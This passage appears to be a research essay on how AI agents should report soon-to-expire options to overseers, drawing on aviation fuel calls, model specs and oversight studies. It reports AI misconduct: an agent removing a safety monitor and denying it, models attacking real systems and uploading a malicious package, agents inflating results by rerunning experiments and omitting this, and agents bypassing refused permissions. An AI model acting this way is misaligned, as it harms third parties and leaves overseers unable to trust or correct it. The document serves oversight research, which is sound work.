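On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Bad weather had delayed traffic into Kennedy Airport, and the flight spent 77 minutes in three holding patterns. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the first officer told controllers during the third that the flight needed "priority" and could wait about five more minutes. Its alternative airport had been Boston, but it no longer had enough fuel to get there. The controllers who handled the flight next were told that it could wait five minutes, but not that it could no longer reach Boston.

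The crew had to abandon their first attempt to land. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer instead told the controller that they would try again and added that they were running out of fuel. The controller proposed a route of about 15 miles before turning back towards the airport and asked whether that was all right for the plane's fuel. "I guess so," the first officer replied. The engines stopped within ten minutes of the failed landing.

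The crew had mentioned nearly every fact that mattered, but never used the words "emergency" or "minimum fuel". The Board blamed the crew for managing fuel badly and failing to communicate an emergency. It listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Under current rules, controllers who hand over a flight that has declared minimum fuel should also pass on its fuel state.

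Standard wording has not removed the confusion. EASA's *In-Flight Fuel Management* (2018), a bulletin from the European regulator, found from incident reports that pilots and controllers often misunderstood and misused the call. The CAA reported the same problem in 2023, more than ten years after the standard took effect. Neither regulator says how often this happens, and incident reports mostly record what went wrong, so they don't show how often the call works. Both regulators recommended training that stresses the call is not an emergency.

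The CAA also warned crews not to use the procedure as a reason to continue a badly planned flight. Option reports carry a similar risk, because a planner could treat reporting a loss as permission to cause it.

### What developers ask of their systems

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. In one such document, the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) requires an agent on a long task to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. A written record might list the permitted tools, a maximum cost, and a time by which the agent must stop. OpenAI warns against making the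 scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to approving everything.

Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones, and avoid lasting bad outcomes that the user may not have meant to allow. It should prefer actions it can easily reverse to those the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run, and afterwards it should record what it did and how to undo it. In one example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The agent should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

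These rules cover much of what an option report needs, but they concern the effects of the agent's own actions, so they don't cover options that expire on their own, such as extending the old database's hosting. The time limit could even make matters worse, because stopping is a safe default only when nothing important is about to expire. If the agent's authority ran out on day 18, it would stop as instructed, and two days later the company would lose the chance to extend the hosting.

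OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that users can now explicitly override this guidance, which they could not do before. This makes sense for someone working on a disposable test system who doesn't want a warning before every deletion. But the user who waives the warnings may not be the person who would lose the option.

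Under a new section on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should make its actions easy to follow and raise any disagreement with its overseers' decisions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another example from the new version, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The agent asks even if the payment is small, because an assumption behind its authority may have failed.

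OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against goals such as finishing quickly. Two agents could therefore judge the same deletion differently, whereas two pilots with the same fuel figures should make the same call. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

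Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on rules. Under it, Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It should also raise doubts before starting a task instead of abandoning it halfway. In the database example, raising doubts first would avoid leaving half the records in each system.

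### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and stay aware that they may trust it too readily. They must also be able to stop it and to override or reverse its output. An overseer can't reverse an output once the means of doing so has expired. This is an argument for option reports, though the article does not mention them.

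High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in critical infrastructure, so the article would probably not cover an ordinary database move. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

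### What the overseer needs to know

The report should first name the course of action that will no longer be available, rather than the step that removes it. For example, "After day 30 we can no longer switch back for $50,000" is more useful than "The old hosting ends on day 30" because it tells the overseer why the contract matters. The report should also say who loses the option, because the company and its customers may want different things.

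The report should next give the last day on which an answer can still make a difference. Because of lead times, this can be well before the option disappears, as with flood defences. The CAA recommends that estimates of a flight's delay include their margin of error and that crews add the margin to the estimate, treating a delay of "15 ± 2 minutes" as 17. Likewise, if the hosting supplier needed 10 days' notice, give or take 2, the agent should allow 12 and place the order by day 18.

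The overseer also needs to know what it would take to keep the option and under what condition the plan would be wrong. That condition should be something the overseer can check or may already know, such as whether a surge in traffic is coming. The agent should also say what it couldn't check, such as the sales forecast, since the overseer may otherwise assume the agent has looked at it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section to the Model Spec in August 2026 about being clear about capabilities and limits.

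Finally, the report should say what the agent will do if nobody answers. The overseer might be ill or might not have seen the message, so silence is weak evidence of approval. If the agent may proceed without an answer, an agent that wants to finish also has a reason to send its report when the overseer is less likely to see it, such as late on a Friday. So when keeping the option costs little, that is usually the better default, but the agent may need permission to spend the money. The overseer can give that permission in advance by including a small budget in the agreed scope. Without one, the agent should say that the option will disappear unless someone acts, and also send the report to a second person.

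### A good report and a poor one

Suppose the agent has postponed the format change, so the company can still return to the old database on day 17. The agent started with a 10% chance of a fault. Its daily comparisons have since found 23 mismatches, whereas a sound database would average 17 over that time and a faulty one 34. A total of 23 is about 0.35 times as likely from a faulty database as from a sound one. The odds of a fault therefore fall from 1:9 to about 0.35:9, which is a chance of about 4%. The agent could send this:

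> **Subject: Keep the old database for another month? Answer needed by noon on day 20**
>
> The hosting for the old database ends on day 30, and the supplier will then erase the data. I have to order any extension by the end of day 20. Without one, if the new database fails after day 30, the company would have to rebuild the records for $500,000 instead of going back to the old database for $50,000. Another month costs $20,000 and keeps customers' records on a second system for longer. My figures don't include the risk of a leak. I estimate a 4% chance of a fault, based on 23 mismatches in 17 days and my rough starting guess of 10%. Letting the hosting end is cheaper if the chance is below 4.4%, so this is close. I can't see the sales forecast or any plans to return to the old system. If you expect a surge in traffic, or might want the old system back, we should extend. Could you reply "extend"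 or "let it end"? If I have no answer by noon on day 20, I will order one more month from the budget you approved.

A poor report on the same day might look like this:

> **Subject: Migration update, day 17**
>
> The new database is running well, and 99.9% of sampled records match. The old hosting will end as scheduled. Some rollback capabilities may be affected. The plan's flexibility score is 7.8 out of 10. Please let me know if you have any concerns.

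Everything in the poor report could be true. If the agent compares 1,000 records a day, 23 mismatches in 17 days means that 99.9% match. But a faulty database would score 99.8%, so the figure sounds reassuring but barely helps an overseer tell whether the database is faulty. "Some rollback capabilities may be affected" has the same weakness as Avianca 52's request for "priority". It mentions the loss without saying how serious it is or what anyone should do. An overseer who knew that a surge was coming would have no reason to connect it with this message.

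In the good report, the agent's default is to extend the hosting if the overseer doesn't reply. This default is debatable, because the agent estimates that extending loses $2,000 on average. But the estimate depends on a guess, and wrongly losing the old database would cost the company more than wrongly keeping it. An overseer who disagrees can change the default in one reply. If the overseer still hasn't replied after a second month, the agent should try to reach someone else before spending another $20,000.

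### One score or a short list

Even if a company defined the flexibility score in the poor report exactly, very different risks could get the same score. Suppose the score is the chance of needing an option multiplied by the extra loss without it. For the old database, this is 4% of $450,000, or $18,000. If another step in the plan ends a $20,000 discount that the company has a 90% chance of using, that step also scores $18,000.

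The company can budget for losing the discount, but a rebuild could do it serious harm, so even a small chance of one might be worth avoiding. News of a surge would raise the database's score to $135,000 and leave the discount's unchanged. An overseer who sees only two equal scores can't tell which depends on the traffic forecast. A single score also doesn't show who bears the loss or which baseline the agent used.

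Scores are still useful when there are too many reports to read. An overseer responsible for a thousand agents needs a way to decide which message to open first. If the agents share a limit on how much they can use up irreversibly, enforcing it requires a running total. A low score can mean that the agent missed something, so the overseer should read a few low-scoring reports as well.

A short list is better than a score for making the decision, but a list of 40 lost options could hide the important one as easily as a score could. The agent can combine options that would be lost together, put the earliest deadline first, and leave out any that no plausible answer would make worth keeping. It should mention what it left out, for example "nine smaller options also close, none worth more than $1,000", and attach the details.

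A company could also borrow aviation's practice of using a fixed phrase. The subject line "last way back" might mean that a plan is about to remove the last affordable way to reverse it, and agents would use the phrase for nothing else. This is harder to define than minimum fuel, because every crew calculates its final reserve before take-off, while "affordable" depends on the company. Someone would have to set a limit on the cost of going back before the plan starts, perhaps $100,000 for the database. Losing the old copy would push the cost past that limit, so the agent would have to use the phrase on day 17.

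## Whether overseers decide better when they are told

Even a well-written option report is useful only if it helps the overseer decide better. The experiments below tested approval prompts, activity logs, permission rules and games in which choices disappear. None tested option reports directly, so applying the results to them requires some inference.

### Approving one action at a time

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 13.6% of them refused the command.

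Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, an AI system that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

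Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is what people usually mean by *approval fatigue*, but it only partly explains why the testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

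There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone whose company depends on a database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product to justify making it the default. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

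Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include deleting a company's old database.

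Other researchers have found similar fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". These are self-reports, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people probably overstate how careful they are.

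*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. People rarely post about an approval that went well, so these counts don't show how often review works, but they do separate missing review from unclear prompts. An option report could make a request more informative, but it could also add to the messages that drive people to stop reading.

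Watching the agent continuously can strain the overseer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped the agents avoid more of them, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental load.

### Deciding about plans

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent refuse 3% of requests for a single permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that plans are a better place than permission requests to report lost options. A plan also shows the steps together before the work starts. An overseer who is already considering changes can probably use a warning better than one who is clicking through dozens of prompts.

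But the contrast doesn't prove this. Most single commands are harmless, so refusing 3% of them might be about right. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Both figures come from ordinary use. A fair test would show the same irreversible step to some people in a plan and to others in a single prompt, then count how many in each group noticed it.

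A separate argument for oversight at the plan level is that refusing one action does not rule out other ways of reaching the same result. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. In the database example, an overseer who refuses the deletion may still lose the easy way back on day 12, when the agent changes the record format. An instruction to keep the easy way back until day 30 would cover both steps.

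### Rules written in advance

People could also settle such questions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

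One group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the actions that an AI model passed on, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third set four rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
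| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because its rules settled few decisions in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 this way. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

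It isn't clear why these participants approved so much. The comparison of approval rates covers only the actions that came back to them under their own rules. Yan also added participants to this group after the original random assignment, although the results were similar without them. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference between this group and the group with AI screening could also be due to chance. The approvals weren't necessarily all mistakes, either. About 90% of the people the assistant asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may simply have liked the idea.

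The result is still a warning against telling an agent to "ask me before you close anything important," which is one obvious way to set up option reports. That instruction postpones the overseer's decision, possibly to a moment when they will approve without much thought. Permission to spend up to $20,000 on keeping the old database would instead settle part of the decision in advance. This somewhat supports giving the sample report a default that applies when nobody answers, although Yan did not test such defaults.

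Zhong and colleagues reduce the number of decisions in another way. Their file system holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review everything once at the end. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. Where changes can be held back, this is better than a report because it preserves the option. But a file system can't undo a sent email or a disclosed password, and the user still has to spot the problem in the final review.

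### Giving the overseer more information

The closest experiment to a test of option reports is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026), which studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

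The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and showed each of four versions of the approval screen to 20 of them. The first had a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to judge whether this broke the instruction. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

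| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Harmful approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last. About 22 of these points came from adding information, and only the last 8 came from organising it. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising the information reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points, but their data are consistent with anything from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence for telling overseers more, but only weak evidence for any particular layout.

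The design of the fourth screen followed four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** Quote the original restriction word for word, so that people don't judge the action against a vague memory of it.
- **Show the exact action.** Take the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, not from the agent's description, and check again if they change after approval.
- **State the combined consequence.** Describe what the action and the earlier steps do together, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work it out.
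- **Keep every claim checkable.** Link each statement to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

All of these apply to option reports, though the second needs a small change. When the old hosting is about to expire, there is no action to show, so the report should quote the contract's end date from the supplier's records.

The fourth screen did not help when the harm depended on how several steps connected. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the plain log. These numbers are small, but an option report most needs to handle this kind of case, because options often disappear through a series of ordinary steps. The statements on the screen were also always correct, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study to find out whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

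Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than in the study. If one request in 100 were harmful and people made mistakes at the same rates as the volunteers, switching from the short description to the fullest screen would lead them to refuse about 19 more harmless requests for every extra harmful one they stopped. For the old database, a missed fault costs about 21 times as much as a needless extension, so at these rates the fullest screen would only just be worth having.

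### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a clearer display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026). They ran three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, and often missed small errors that mattered. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 results were wrong.

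The second study compared three other ways of summarising the agent's work. The most successful one listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. This list is close to the part of an option report that covers fragility. The researchers built a new screen around it, and in the third study each person judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the old screen for some tasks and the new one for others.

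| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster, but the difference in accuracy was about two judgements out of 48. Their confidence rose most when they had accepted a bad answer. A useful gain in accuracy is still possible, since the study had only 12 people, but there is no good evidence of one in its results.

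The green ticks next to each requirement may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly marked as complete still got a tick. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the evidence came from a trusted record instead, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the combined statement than with the log. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the source of the evidence was the reason.

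The list of assumptions did have some value, because three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them. An overseer who reads "I have assumed that you won't need the old system again" has something specific to object to, and may know about the possible merger. A row of completed checks is more likely to reassure than to prompt an objection. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all seemed sensible, without checking whether the agent had carried them out properly.

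### When the overseer is another AI

An AI overseer doesn't get tired of prompts, so it can help show how much of the difficulty is fatigue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five AI models as supervisors of other agents in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the supervisor could let the step proceed or replace it with another action. It could replace only one step per run, and it did not know how the run would end. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 were heading for failure.

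After an intervention, the researchers restored the exact situation before that step and had the original agent continue from the new action five times. They compared its success rate with its rate when it repeated its original action from the same point. This removed the cases in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

The supervisors were fairly good at recognising trouble. They intervened in nearly all the failing runs, and in between 1 and 8 of the 25 good ones. But their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. After subtracting 5 points for each interruption, the average gain over all 87 runs was between 18 and 29 points. False alarms did almost no damage because the agents usually finished the task anyway, though a real customer or colleague might mind them more.

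As a supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. Its corrections raised success by 45 points when the researchers gave it the whole run and told it that the agent had failed, but by 31 points when it had to decide as the run unfolded. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap.

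The supervisors had a full record of the run but no option report, and the failures were ones the agents made repeatedly. Even so, the results suggest that a general warning is not enough. A useful report connects the warning to the decision that can still change the outcome. An overseer who learns on day 5 only that "the migration carries some risk" may ask for another test and think they have dealt with the problem, while the order for more hosting still has to go out by day 20.

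### Paying too much to keep an option

In most of these experiments, people approved too much. A report about lost options could make them approve too little. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three rooms, each behind a door. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, while moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, but the players didn't know this.

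Some players had doors that always stayed available. For the rest, a door shrank each time they clicked elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 such clicks unless they went back to it. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for the other players. They earned 14% less than they would have by staying in one room throughout, while the other players earned 8% less.

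Some of this switching was sensible, because players had to find out what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that all three rooms paid the same on average. Players with more information switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. The effect also persisted when the researchers made the cost of switching more noticeable. A final experiment gave some initial evidence that people were avoiding a loss rather than seeking flexibility for its own sake.

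Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, found the same effect with 63 students and a game about slot machines. When machines could disappear, students switched between them 8.9 times on average instead of 5.5. The effect was much larger when the researchers told students that a machine's payouts would fall as they used it, which is when an alternative would be useful. Neth and colleagues argue that keeping options open may be a reasonable response to a changing world, and that the original game was unusually hard because its rooms were so similar. They cite *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009), in which people gave up inferior options more readily when the differences were easier to see.

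Overseeing an AI agent is different from clicking on doors for a few cents, but overseers could plausibly also pay too much to keep options open. "This option will disappear on day 30" is true of many options that aren't worth paying to keep. If the chance of a fault is 2%, the old database is one of them, and an overseer who received ten reports like that and kept every option would lose $110,000 on average.

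Directing people's attention to bad outcomes can also improve their choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with an uncertain future. Some used a computer tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

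Whether that is an improvement depends on what people know. If nobody can estimate the chance of a fault, looking hard at the worst case is reasonable. If the company knows from a thousand similar moves that the chance is 2%, doing so may just lead it to pay too much for storage. There is little other evidence to compare this with. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two reached opposite conclusions about its effect on confidence, and the third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to a problem's wording.

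### Stating the cost of waiting

The obvious remedy for excess caution is to show overseers what they give up by keeping an option alongside what they lose by letting it go. The door experiments suggest that this alone may not be enough. Shin and Ariely's players kept switching even when the cost of switching was more noticeable. In Neth and colleagues' game, a token rolled off the player's remaining stack with every click, including clicks used to switch, but the threat of losing a machine still affected how people played.

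A direct comparison may work better than a price alone. If people find it easier to let an option go when they can see that another is better, as in Ejova and colleagues' study, the agent should work out the totals for the overseer. With a 4% chance of a fault, it could write, "Extending costs $22,000 on average, including the risk of a fault. Letting it end costs $20,000." If it wrote only "Another month costs $20,000", the overseer would have to do that calculation while thinking about a possible $500,000 rebuild.

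The report can also describe waiting as a loss, when it is one. For example, keeping the old database leaves customers' records exposed on a second system for another month. If people are mainly averse to losing things, mentioning this may balance the warning better than mentioning a storage bill. But the agent could also push the overseer towards either answer through its choice of words, so it should describe the losses on both sides in the same terms.

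No one has tested any of this wording with overseers of AI agents. A suitable experiment would include some options worth keeping and some not. One group would see only the loss, and another would see the totals for both choices. The researchers would need to count both the valuable options people let go and the worthless ones they gave something up to keep, because otherwise a report that made everyone say "wait" would look like a success.

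## Whether the report can be trusted

In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, every statement on the screen was correct, but a real option report can mislead an overseer in three ways. The planner may lack the information to tell that it is closing an option, for example when one of the company's hidden rules closes it. It may be mistaken about its situation and sincerely report something false. Or it may gain from making the report slightly misleading. A planner that lacks information can at least list what it couldn't check, but a mistaken planner can't identify what to list, and one that gains from misleading the overseer may leave things off the list.

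### A sincere report can understate the stakes

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test designers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation.

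Most of the evidence suggested that the systems were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the same model each result the original had received, without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the results as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Even if the model had sent an option report and believed every word of it, the report could have listed each step accurately and still concluded that nothing was irreversible, because anyone can reset a simulation. It would have named no outside party, because simulated companies have nothing to lose. Mistaking a real system for a simulation can distort every figure in a report. At a 10% chance of a fault, deleting the old database costs the company $50,000 on average. An agent that is 99% sure it is working on a disposable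 test copy would report 1% of that, or $500.

Option reports might have helped in another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. If the model had reported this assumption, a human overseer could easily have corrected it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

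It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 was sincere. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the incident to ask whether the model's actions might be causing real harm, the model admitted they might in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Clues that the target was real made the model say so more often but barely changed how often it went ahead. It abandoned the upload to the real repository only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading. An overseer with only the report would have been even less able to tell a mistake from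 a deception.

The answers also depended on when Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model had decided on the upload, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of answers. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the package, the figure was close to zero. This is one incident, but it suggests that an overseer should ask a planner about its assumptions before the planner has put much work into a plan.

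### Reports that make the work look better

Agents also leave out of their reports facts they recorded in their working notes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training AI models. Both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own at all.

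The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that other people had invented them. Owen and Bye say this wasn't directly untrue, and they could not tell how much it reflected cheating or confusion. An overseer who checks only for false statements would have passed these write-ups and the poor report about the database.

Training may encourage this. Developers often train models with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs. A model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while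 OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
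| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. These were versions of an older model without safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents companies use now. But the result is a reason to expect trouble if a company rates agents by how many jobs they finish, because an agent that tries to please its grader would then play down any lost option that might delay the job.

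### What an overseer can learn from claims nobody can check

The robot in the off-switch game wanted what the human wanted. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a person who acts on the message when the two want somewhat different things and there is no penalty for lying. They showed that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the message can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

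Suppose the ideal time to keep the old database is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 days, and only the agent knows what it is. The overseer wants to keep the database for exactly that long. The agent would prefer 10 days less, so that it can finish sooner. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between how long the database is kept and how long that side prefers.

An exact figure can't work. If the overseer believed whatever figure the agent gave, the agent would say 30 days when it knew the right answer was 40. If the overseer expected this and added 10 days to every figure, the agent would say 20, and the figures would become meaningless.

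But the agent can truthfully report whether the right answer is "short", meaning 0 to 50 days, or "long", meaning 50 to 60. The overseer responds with the middle of the range, 25 or 55 days. If the right answer is 50 days, the agent wants 40, which is halfway between 25 and 55, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers to say "short" when the right answer is below 50 days and "long" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

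Dean (2017) derives the general rule for this kind of example in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lectures on game theory. From longest to shortest, each range is shorter than the one before it by four times the gap between the two sides' preferences. For each of several gaps, the table gives the most informative set of messages and the overseer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

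| How much sooner the agent wants to finish | Ranges it can truthfully report, in days | Overseer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0–27, 27–46, 46–57, 57–60 | 6 days |
| 4 days | 0–36, 36–56, 56–60 | 9 days |
| 10 days | 0–50, 50–60 | 13 days |
| 15 days or more | 0–60 | 17 days |

With a gap of 15 days or more, the overseer learns nothing from the agent's message. With smaller gaps, the ranges are narrowest where the agent recommends a long wait, which it would rather avoid. An overseer can therefore learn more from an agent that recommends a long wait than from one that says it is safe to finish.

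The model assumes that both sides know how far apart their preferences are, but overseers of AI agents rarely know this. Even when the gap is small, the messages may carry no information, because, as Dean notes, there is always another stable outcome in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them.

### When silence is bad news

The result changes if the overseer can check what the agent claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but must not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should infer that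 a seller who says nothing has an empty box, so the seller does best to give the exact number.

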